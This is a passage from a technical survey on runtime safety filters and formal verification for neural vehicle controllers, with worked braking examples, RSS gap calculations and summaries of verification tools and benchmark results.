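$$a = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s' \in \Omega, \\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the braking example, $\Omega$ is the set $h \ge 0$ and the backup is full braking. The network outputs zero, so the car coasts at 6 m/s until it is 3.6 m from the obstacle, 0.73 seconds after the start. The filter then brakes at 5 m/s² and the car comes to rest at the obstacle.

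The prediction matters because real filters run at intervals. Suppose the filter runs every 0.05 seconds and checks only the current state. At 0.70 seconds the car is 3.8 m away and still in the safe set. At the next check it is 3.5 m away, 0.1 m too close to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. A filter that predicts one step ahead brakes at 3.8 m and stops the car 0.2 m short of the obstacle.

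A Simplex filter can allow only states from which its backup is certain to recover. If the verified backup brakes at 3 m/s², the filter has to take over 6 m from the obstacle, even when the vehicle could brake much harder. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this restriction by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers. The software works out at run time which region each backup can handle in the current context, and it can switch between backups during a recovery. In their tests, the robot's main controller had learned by imitation, and the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

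Switching also causes chattering, in which control alternates rapidly between the filter and the learned controller. The example avoids this only because the model is exact, so full braking at 5 m/s² keeps the car on the boundary and the filter stays active until the car stops. With the smaller safe set, which assumes braking at 3 m/s², full braking on a dry road moves the car back inside the set. The filter then releases the brakes, the network lets the car coast, and the car soon returns to the boundary. The brakes are on for about 60 per cent of the time, and the average deceleration is the assumed 3 m/s². Passengers would feel repeated jolts. Keeping the backup controller active for longer reduces the jolts, but Hess and colleagues note that the learned controller is then used less.

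### The barrier filter

A barrier filter replaces the switch with a small optimisation at each time step. It looks for the action closest to the controller's choice that still satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_{a}\ \big(a - \pi(s)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(s, a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)), \quad |a| \le 5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve quickly. For the car with $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition reduces to an upper limit on the acceleration while the car moves forwards:

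$$a \le \frac{10\,h}{v} - 5.$$

As calculated earlier, the car may coast until $h$ falls to 3 m, which happens 6.6 m from the obstacle. The filter then begins to brake gently. By the time the car is 3.6 m away, where the switching filter would brake fully, it is already braking at about 3 m/s². The braking demand peaks at about 4 m/s², and the car creeps over the last few centimetres.

Hess and colleagues therefore describe barrier filters as smooth versions of switching filters that avoid the chattering of a hard switch, but Jäger and colleagues say that filters based on online optimisation introduce chattering. Hess and colleagues partly agree, since they also list chattering near the boundary among the problems that persist across all methods. In the car example, how smoothly the filter acts depends on $\alpha$. With a very steep $\alpha$, the filter does not intervene until just before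 the boundary and then behaves much like a switch.

The optimisation can also have no solution. This never happens with a single well-chosen barrier function for the obstacle in front, because full braking always satisfies it. But a second condition, for a car close behind, might limit how hard the controlled car may brake. If the first condition requires braking of at least 4 m/s² and the second allows at most 3 m/s², no action satisfies both, and the developer has to decide in advance what the filter will do.

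He, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-action control barrier functions* that small errors in a learned barrier function can invalidate the guarantee or leave the optimisation without a solution. They therefore train towards a stricter condition, which requires that from every state in the safe set, some action leads to a next state that is inside the set by at least a fixed amount. An approximation with sufficiently small errors then still satisfies the original condition.

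They also address the heavy computation required when the constraint contains a large network. They learn a function $Q(s, a)$ that rates each action directly, so the filter doesn't have to predict the next state for every possible action, as it would with a function of the state alone. They make $Q$ quadratic in $a$, which keeps the filter's problem simple even when the dynamics are complicated. They tested this only in simulation, on an inverted pendulum with elastic walls, which is a very different system from a car in traffic.

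### Planning an escape

Both filters above need a large safe set, and computing one is hard. A predictive filter can work with a small set that is easy to verify, because at each step it plans actions that lead into that set. Hess and colleagues use as this set the states in which the car is in front of the obstacle and not moving forwards. The filter searches for sequences of actions that reach the set within a fixed number of steps without breaking a constraint on the way. Among these, it picks one whose first action is closest to the controller's choice. It applies that first action and plans again at the next step.

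With 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, the plan covers 1.5 seconds. Full braking removes at most $30 \times 0.05 \times 5 = 7.5$ m/s, so the filter can handle speeds up to 7.5 m/s. The example car, at 6 m/s, begins braking at nearly the same point as with the switching filter, even though nobody has computed the largest safe set. At 8 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, the car could still stop with 1.6 m to spare, but stopping takes 1.6 seconds, so the filter finds no plan. Two more steps would make the plan long enough for the car to stop. For systems with complicated dynamics, each extra step makes the optimisation harder to finish in time.

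The *gatekeeper* method (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*) avoids most of that optimisation. Each candidate plan follows the controller's intended trajectory until a switching time, then follows a backup trajectory into a known safe set, so the method only has to choose the switching time. If a candidate satisfies the constraints until it reaches the safe set, the software commits to it. If no candidate does, the vehicle continues on the last committed plan.

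For the braking car, the intended trajectory is to coast and the backup is full braking. Every switching time up to 0.73 seconds gives a valid plan, and switching at the latest of these times changes the controller's behaviour least. After that time no new plan is valid, so the car carries out the braking it has already committed to. If the first plan was valid and the model is right, then by induction the car is always on a plan that is safe forever.

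Agrawal and Panagou tested this by simulating three aircraft-like vehicles flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The vehicles could not stop, because their speed had to stay between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum. The backup was to join the leader's path, which a planner had checked beforehand.

| Method | Entered a forbidden zone? | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gatekeeper | no | 3.61 s |
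| Barrier filter | yes | 9.49 s |
| Full trajectory optimisation | yes | 302.65 s |

The comparison favours gatekeeper in some respects. The barrier filter's functions may not have been valid barrier functions under the limits on speed and turning, so its violations do not contradict the theory. Planning the leader's path beforehand took about 13 seconds. The test left out disturbances and collisions between the vehicles, although an earlier version of the method does handle disturbances. The result still shows how valuable a good escape route can be, because an aircraft cannot stop and wait as a car can, and without the leader's path the method would have needed another safe set.

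### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety goals depend on the order of events as well as on the current state. For these, researchers compute a shield from a temporal-logic formula. They divide the system into a finite number of states, translate the formula into a small state machine that tracks what has happened so far, and combine the two. An algorithm then treats the combined model as a game against the environment and marks every state that violates the formula. It keeps marking states from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, until there are no more to mark. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

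In a simple example, a car moves along a row of cells. At each step it may change its speed by one cell per step, and then it moves at the new speed. From speed 3, it needs $2 + 1 + 0 = 3$ cells to stop. If an obstacle leaves five free cells ahead, keeping speed 3 would use three and leave two, which is too few to stop, so the shield blocks this action. Slowing to speed 2 leaves three cells, of which the car needs one, so the shield allows it.

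Under the response requirement from the earlier formula, the car must also stand still within three steps whenever a stop signal appears. A car at speed 4 would need four steps, so if the signal can appear at any moment, the shield must keep the car at speed 3 or below even on an empty road, before any signal has appeared. A filter that checks only the distance to the obstacle would not enforce this limit.

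The approach needs a finite model, so the car's continuous state has to be divided into a grid, and this approximation must err towards caution or the guarantee does not carry over to the real car. The number of states is also multiplied by the number of situations that must be tracked to check the formula. In reinforcement learning, a shield can also operate during training, which keeps the learner from trying forbidden actions but requires the model to be available before training starts.

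### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

All of these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose the filter assumes brakes of 5 m/s² and the real ones deliver only 4 m/s². The switching filter still waits until the car is 3.6 m away, but stopping from 6 m/s now takes 4.5 m. The car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{6^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 3.6} \approx 2.7\ \text{m/s}.$$

The barrier filter's result depends on how the brakes are weak:

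| Filter | Brakes cannot exceed 4 m/s² | Brakes deliver four fifths of any command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching, built for 5 m/s² | hits at 2.7 m/s | hits at 2.7 m/s |
| Barrier with $\alpha(h) = 2h$, built for 5 m/s² | no collision | hits at 1.3 m/s |
| Switching, built for 4 m/s² | stops in time | stops in time |

Under the first kind of fault, the barrier filter avoids the collision because it starts braking early and rarely commands more than 4 m/s². This outcome isn't guaranteed, because at higher speeds the filter commands closer to 5 m/s² and weaker brakes would matter more. With the predictive filter, once the car slows less than planned, no plan satisfies the constraints any more, and the outcome depends on the fallback. If the fallback is full braking, the car hits the obstacle at roughly the same speed as with the switching filter.

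A robust barrier filter requires the condition to hold under the worst disturbance within a bound:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{d}\ \nabla h \cdot f(s, a, d) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

If the brakes may deliver as little as 3 m/s², the filter has to use $h = -x - v^2/6$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, it begins braking 9 m from the obstacle instead of 6.6 m. The example car starts at 8 m, so the filter overrides the network immediately. On a dry road, 9 m is more than twice the distance the car needs to stop. In traffic, such a filter might brake for many obstacles that would have moved away in time.

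Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, measured the trade-off for adaptive cruise control. They tested 11 learned controllers and one conventional one, all left unchanged, in simulations where the car became heavier, drove on a slope or lost part of its actuator force. The lead car braked or drove in stop-and-go traffic. An episode counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds.

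| Filter | Safe episodes out of 2,400 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier filter with one model | 1,785 | 74.4% |
| Fixed margin from measured errors | 2,133 | 88.9% |
| Margin that adapts during the drive | 2,262 | 94.3% |
| Barrier filter that must satisfy eight models | 2,375 | 99.0% |

None of these filters let the car collide, so the differences concern following distance. On average, the robust filter in the last row corrected the controller's action by only about 1 per cent more than the filter in the first row, although the sharpest changes in acceleration increased from 2.6 to 3.0 m/s³. Its eight models included the mass, slope and actuator strength of every test condition, an advantage it would not have in a real car. In a separate comparison of computing time, the adaptive filter took 21 per cent less time than the robust one, but was safe in 161 of 180 episodes, compared with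 170 for the robust filter.

Zhou and colleagues set the fixed margin by conformal calibration, recording 500 one-step prediction errors and using the 451st smallest as the margin. If conditions stay the same, the next error has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within this margin. This guarantee covers one step, but an episode had up to 500. It also fails if the optimisation has no solution and the filter falls back on maximum braking. In another of their tests, a well-chosen fixed margin did as well as the adaptive one, so the case for adapting the margin during the drive is weak.

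*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) instead proposes a filter that intervenes more when the learned controller's confidence is low and less when it is high. This addresses a gap, because the filter continues to act outside its operational design domain, where its guarantee no longer holds. But like the confidence threshold for the motorway feature, the scheme works only if low confidence signals risk.

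### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An obstacle that stands still is easier to handle than a car that may brake at any moment. For traffic, the best-known constraint is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car gives a minimum gap:

$$d_{\min} = v_r \tau + \frac{a_r \tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r \tau)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}.$$

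Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\tau$ is the rear car's response time, $a_r$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the weakest braking it will apply afterwards, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

The formula describes a case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.25 m and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 5 m/s² and needs another 44.1 m to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is about 29 m. This is shorter than the 34 m that a headway of 1.7 seconds would require at the same speed.

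When the gap falls below the minimum, the rule requires the car to accelerate at no more than $a_r$ during the response time, then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A filter can enforce this the same way it enforces the braking rule. RSS also has rules for sideways distances, right of way and limited visibility.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
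| --- | --- |
| None | 29 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 44 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| Both cars brake 1 m/s² less, as on a 10 per cent downhill slope | 37 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 14 m |

A developer could therefore halve the required gap by assuming that the front car brakes no harder than the rear one. The proof would still be valid, but its guarantee would not hold if the front car braked harder. Cautious values require larger gaps, which other cars can merge into in dense traffic. If a car 5 m long merges into the middle of a 29 m gap, it leaves about 12 m on each side, and the rear car has to fall back, which may invite the next driver to merge.

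IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out which assumptions a safety model for automated driving should consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It does not fix the numbers, so two developers can both follow it and still arrive at gaps as different as those in the table.

RSS also covers only the collisions the automated car would be responsible for. A car that follows every RSS rule can still be hit from behind by another driver, and people can be injured. A safety case that relies on RSS therefore supports a narrower claim than "the car does not collide".

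Brosowsky (2023), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, extended the RSS rule and built it into a learned car-following controller. The last layer of the network can output only actions from the allowed set. If the set has corners, the network can choose how much weight to give each corner, and the weighted average always lies inside the set. When acceleration is the only action, the corners are the lowest and highest allowed values. The network learns with the constraint in place, whereas a filter added after training changes actions the network learned without it. The formal guarantee against rear-end collisions still depends on the braking assumptions and a correct measurement of the gap.

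### Guards on frozen driving policies

Large driving networks that turn camera images into a planned path are expensive to retrain, so researchers have started to add filters to networks that are already trained. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues, lists runtime safety assurance among the open challenges.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter. It leaves the weights of a driving network called TFv6 unchanged and corrects only the network's final throttle, brake and steering commands. Five rules constrain these commands, one each for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The filter chooses the command closest to the network's own that satisfies all five.

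The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance but leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the values from the RSS example, it would require 25 m instead of 29 m. The rule considers only obstacles near the network's planned path, which avoids braking for cars parked at the kerb. A radar channel also detects solid objects that the camera system does not recognise. In one simulated case, the network drove towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard intervened.

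The researchers used 100 pairs of short simulated routes, with three runs each. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one has familiar objects and layouts and the other has unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
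| Routes with a collision with a static object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes driven too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved two kinds of collision, a substantial gain for an untrained module. It did not come close to eliminating collisions, which a valid invariance proof would do, partly because it gets its information about the scene from the network it supervises. If neither the network nor the radar detects an obstacle, no rule applies. Even a small measurement error can defeat a filter without a margin. In the braking example, a sensor that overstates the distance by half a metre delays braking until the car is 3.1 m from the obstacle, which it then hits at 2.2 m/s.

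Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the figures without the guard from a public leaderboard and ran the guarded version themselves with the same weights. Differences between the two set-ups could account for some of the improvement.

The slower driving shows a second limit. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable command and stopped the car. The simulation counted this as a timeout, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane is a hazard. The guard cannot move the car out of the lane because it can only restrict what the network proposes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that run-time filters mostly concern collisions and local manoeuvres. It adds a check on whether a command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints and stay within its remaining budget.

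*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) addresses when a filter should hand control back to the learned controller. A conventional filter lets the learned controller continue as long as some backup could still prevent a crash. Guan and Li first work out the states from which the learned controller itself would stay safe forever, and leave its actions unchanged there. When the vehicle is outside these states, a second network adds a correction that brings it back as quickly as possible.

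For the network that always outputs zero, the correction would then start 8 m from the obstacle instead of 3.6 m, because the network's own safe region contains no state in which the car moves forwards. With full braking, the car would stop 4.4 m short of the obstacle and stay there indefinitely, since the original controller never accelerates. A network that drives better would have a larger safe region and need fewer corrections.

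On 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the method reduced safety incidents by 48 per cent. The theory predicts a larger reduction, but it assumes that the next state follows exactly from the current state and action, and that the two regions are known. The implementation only estimates the regions, by comparing the outputs of neural networks with chosen thresholds, and other drivers do not behave deterministically. The remaining incidents therefore need not contradict the theory.

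### Filters that work on camera images

The guards described so far need a list of objects with positions and speeds. Some constraints, such as not spilling a drink, are hard to write in those terms. A latent safety filter instead uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$ and predicts how $z$ will change after each action.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes how to build one. People label images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier trained on these labels outputs a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures. The Hamilton-Jacobi recursion described earlier then gives the value function $V(z)$, with $z$ replacing the state and the world model replacing the equations of motion.

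At run time, the filter predicts the next list, $z'$, that would follow from the controller's action. If $V(z')$ is above a chosen threshold, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, a second learned policy picks the action with the highest value instead. In the paper's experiments, $z$ has 544 numbers, which is far too many for a grid, so the solution has to be approximated with reinforcement learning.

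Normally, the failures to avoid are specified during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the constraint afterwards with an image of the situation to avoid. Its training treats images from the world model's data as possible constraints, so that one value function covers many of them. A safety engineer would still need to know which other situations the system treats as similar to the image.

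The margin, dynamics, value function and backup policy of such a filter all come from data, so a wrong prediction can hide a danger from all the later steps. If the world model was trained only on dry roads, it may predict that the car will stop in time on ice, and the value function will rate the predicted images as safe. The recursion cannot correct this error because it treats the world model as the true dynamics. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses such wrong predictions.

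## Machine-checked verification of neural controllers

A safety filter does not check the network behind it. If the network is small, a computer can instead prove, before the car drives, that this particular network never violates the constraint when it controls a model of the car.

Verification tools mostly deal with networks in isolation. This open-loop verification typically checks whether a network still classifies an image correctly after noise is added. Closed-loop verification covers a network that repeatedly acts on a system, for example to keep a car at a safe distance for some time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses both examples to distinguish the two problems. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the closed-loop problem is often harder. Some methods for it follow the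 loop for a limited number of steps, while others look for an argument that covers an unlimited run.

### Enclosing the possible states

Closed-loop reachability analysis starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. The box is defined by a range for each state variable. The software computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. It combines these bounds with the equations of motion to get a new box that contains every possible next state, and repeats this until the end of the time horizon. If no box contains a forbidden state, no trajectory reaches one. If a box does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes also contain states that the system can never reach.

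A toy example can be worked by hand. A cart approaches a wall, and once a second its controller sets the speed $u$ directly from the gap $g$. The network is a single ReLU neuron, a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise:

$$u = 0.5\,\max(0,\ g - 2), \qquad g' = g - u.$$

The cart slows as it gets closer and never comes nearer than 2 m. Suppose it starts between 6 and 8 m away. Over this range the network outputs between 2 and 3 m/s, so the gap after one step is at least $6 - 3 = 3$ m and at most $8 - 2 = 6$ m. For gaps between 3 and 6 m, the output is between 0.5 and 2 m/s, so the gap after the second step is between $3 - 2 = 1$ m and $6 - 0.5 = 5.5$ m.

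| Step | Gaps the cart can really have | Enclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 to 8 m | 6 to 8 m |
| 1 | 4 to 5 m | 3 to 6 m |
| 2 | 3 to 3.5 m | 1 to 5.5 m |
| 3 | 2.5 to 2.75 m | −0.75 to 5.5 m |

The true range halves at every step, but the enclosure grows, and after three steps it includes a collision. The error arises because the calculation treats the gap and the speed as independent. In the first step, it gets 3 m by combining the smallest gap, 6 m, with a speed of 3 m/s, which the network chooses only at 8 m. The same error occurs in the next step, which starts from a wider enclosure.

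Splitting the starting range helps a little. If the software treats 6 to 7 m and 7 to 8 m separately, the lower bound is 0.875 m after three steps, which rules out a collision, but −0.25 m after four. Keeping the formula helps much more. Everywhere in the starting range, $u = 0.5g - 1$, so $g' = 0.5g + 1$, and the range of $g'$ is exactly 4 to 5 m.

That substitution works because the neuron is active throughout the range. Over the range from 1 to 5 m, the neuron switches on at 2 m, so no single straight line describes it, and the software uses straight lines as bounds instead. The upper bound, $0.375(g - 1)$, is exact at both ends but 0.375 m/s too high at 2 m. Splitting the range at 2 m removes the error but creates two cases instead of one. With ten such neurons, there can be 1,024 cases.

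In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine these ideas in a program called CLIPPER, which keeps linear formulas across time steps and can split later boxes as well as the first one. On two test problems, splitting later boxes made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, with 96 pieces in both cases. On the standard benchmarks, the program never selected a neuron to split. In the initial analysis of one of the controllers, only 7 of its 500 neurons could be either on or off. Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, so they may be a bigger obstacle than the network for small controllers.

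Boxes also fit poorly when the set of states rotates, as it does when a vehicle changes heading. An upright box around a tilted set includes corners outside the set, and this excess adds up over time. CORA, an established tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses more flexible shapes and was faster than CLIPPER on a steered vehicle and two robot navigation tasks.

### The 2026 competition

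Developers compare their closed-loop tools every year at ARCH-COMP, which they describe as a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows selected results for three of the tools, with run times in seconds for the problems they verified.

| Task | Hidden layers | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
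| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steering a simple car model to a target | 1 layer of 500 | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor altitude | 3 layers of 64 | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not verified |
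| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 4 | 40 s | not verified | no result | not verified |

The two navigation networks are the same size and do the same job, but one learned from sets of slightly different states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. A developer who intends to verify a controller should therefore probably plan for verification before training it.

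The cruise-control proof covers only five seconds of driving, in which the cars start at least 79 m apart and the lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². The network has to keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance its car travels in 1.4 seconds. The lead car is still moving at roughly 23 m/s when the five seconds end.

Tools can often verify harder problems only for smaller sets of starting states. In one benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds. CORA verified this after its developers shrank each range of starting values to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original four-dimensional box. Nobody has yet solved the docking problem, which has simple dynamics but a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the list of solved problems barely changed.

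The verdict can also depend on how the model represents time. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into a required range of angles, assuming that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found that the requirement fails when they approximate the motion in discrete steps. A developer would have to show that the model's timing matches the vehicle's.

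Because of this approximation, CLIPPER's results are not comparable with those in the table. Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 benchmark problems from the 2025 competition and certified six of the eight requirements that hold. CLIPPER solved every problem that any of the tools they compared it with solved.

### Learning a barrier function and checking it

In the toy example, the enclosure fails at the third step although the cart is safe forever. A barrier function can prove the cart's safety without following trajectories. For a controller that acts in steps, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a function $B$ with the opposite sign from $h$. $B$ must be at most some threshold $\delta$ in every starting state and above $\delta$ in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at most $\delta$ at one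 step, it must be at most $\delta$ at the next.

Two programs, a learner and a verifier, can search for such a function together. The learner, often a neural network itself, fits a candidate to sampled states. The verifier is a solver that looks for any state, sampled or not, where the candidate breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its training data and fits a new candidate. If the verifier proves that none exists, the candidate is a valid barrier function.

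For the cart, suppose the learner proposes $B(g) = -g$ with $\delta = -3$, meaning that a gap of at least 3 m should stay at least 3 m. The verifier returns the counterexample $g = 3$, because the next gap is 2.5 m. A 2.5 m gap isn't a collision, so the counterexample rules out the candidate but doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The learner then tries $\delta = -2$. For every gap of 2 m or more, the next gap is $0.5g + 1$, which is also at least 2 m. The verifier therefore finds no counterexample, and safety is proved for an unlimited time.

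If the network is unsafe, no candidate can pass, and the loop runs until someone stops it. It may also keep running because the learner isn't flexible enough or the solver is too slow, so a failed search does not show whether the controller is safe. Solvers slow down quickly as variables are added. In Alavi and colleagues' tests, a counterexample-guided method took 47.5 seconds on a predator–prey model with two variables and did not finish within 12 hours on the version with three.

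Their own method avoids the solver by handling only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The toy cart with its controller is monotone, since a larger gap now always means a larger gap a second later. It is therefore enough to evaluate the next gap at 6 m and 8 m, which gives 4 m and 5 m. Gaps from 6 to 8 m lead to next gaps from 4 to 5 m, an exact range that the enclosure did not find.

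Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system has a monotone barrier function, provided that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes the state safe. They divide the state space into cells and train a network that is monotone by construction. They need to check only the lowest and highest corners of each cell. Training stops when the loss is exactly zero, which means the barrier conditions hold at all those corners and therefore everywhere.

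| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator–prey model | 100 | 107 | 10 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |

These systems are far larger than anything in ARCH-COMP, but the task is different. The method learns the barrier function, and in control problems the controller too, whereas the competition tools have to check a network that somebody else trained. The method also assumes monotonicity, which the simulator queries don't confirm. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables if the number of cells doesn't grow as well.

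The braking car would not be monotone with any sensible controller. Of two cars at the same speed, the one closer to the obstacle brakes harder, so a moment later it is further forward but slower, and the ordering is lost. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their tests cover traffic flow, oscillators and biological models, not vehicle controllers.

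### A highway controller in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. A safety claim in it has the form

$$\text{assumptions} \rightarrow \big[(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*\big]\ \text{no collision}.$$

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the brackets mean that the claim holds after every possible run. The proof uses induction with an invariant, so it covers runs of any length.

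Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied it to a highway-driving problem from the ABZ 2025 case study, with two cars in one lane. The controlled car reacts at least every $T$ seconds, and its brakes may deliver any force between a minimum and a maximum. The researchers proved that any controller is safe if it chooses only accelerations that meet a certain condition and otherwise falls back on a fixed response, which is braking when the controlled car is behind. For a following car that will still be moving after $T$ seconds, the condition can be rearranged into the RSS minimum gap, with the chosen acceleration in place of the maximum.

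The proof is symbolic, so it holds for every permitted reaction time, car length and braking force. After the researchers supplied the invariants, the theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the main proofs for the car behind and the car ahead in about 15 seconds each.

To connect this to a network, Prebet and colleagues derived a formula for which of three actions (brake, coast or accelerate) is safe in each state. A second tool, NCubeV, then searched for states inside the invariant where the network picks an unsafe action. If it had found none, the network would have been safe on trips of any length, but it found such states for both networks they trained.

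| | First network | Retrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with an unsafe action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The networks cannot be ranked by comparing the columns, because the first search covered two cars and the second up to five. Comparing the search with ordinary testing is more informative. The retrained network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and its training included cars that braked suddenly. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but the search still found thousands of situations in which it crashes. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 such runs, and in none when a run-time monitor based on the same formula corrected its actions.

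The work also uncovered several mismatches between the written specification and the simulator that came with it:

- In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and accelerates.
- The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always delivers full force.
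- The front car hardly ever brakes hard in the simulator, so a network has little chance to learn the right response.
- The simulator occasionally produces speeds outside the permitted range.

Some crashes came from the simulator's assumption that speed is constant within each time step. In 181 of the retrained network's cases in ordinary traffic, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which contradicts the proof. In the braking example, full braking from 6 m/s takes 3.6 m, but a simulation with 0.1-second steps that moves the car at the speed it had when the step began gives 3.9 m. A car 3.7 m from the obstacle would crash in that simulation but stop in time with 0.01-second steps. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

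They blame the simulator for the mismatches because the written specification supports their model, but they acknowledge that a model can also be wrong. For a safety case, the mismatches matter as much as the proof. A team that trains on one description of the car and verifies against another has to find out which one matches the real vehicle.

### From position and speed to camera images

The ARCH-COMP networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A small 256-by-256-pixel colour image has 196,608 input values, and networks that drive from camera images commonly have millions of weights. Faster hardware and better bounds will narrow this gap, but Sasaki and colleagues saw almost no change in what the tools could solve from 2025 to 2026.

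Besides the problem of size, a proof needs a definition of the inputs it covers. For the cart, "every gap from 6 to 8 m" is a range of numbers. For a camera, the definition would have to include every image that could show an obstacle 6 to 8 m away, including at night, in rain or through a dirty lens. This is as hard as defining a pedestrian in pixels. An open-loop proof can cover small changes to the pixels of one photograph, but a photograph of the same scene in rain would differ by far more.

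Researchers get around this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking problem from Cai, Fan and Bak. In this problem, a generator turns the distance to a stopped obstacle and four small random numbers into an image. The controller receives this image and the speed 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, they had neither a proof nor a simulated crash for 3,868 of the cells.

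CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those cells and left 2,752 open, more than a quarter of the total. The experiment took 120 hours on a faster processor. One of CLIPPER's three methods classifies a cell as safe if drag alone would slow the car enough, so it doesn't use the network. The problem has two state variables, one stationary obstacle and no other traffic.

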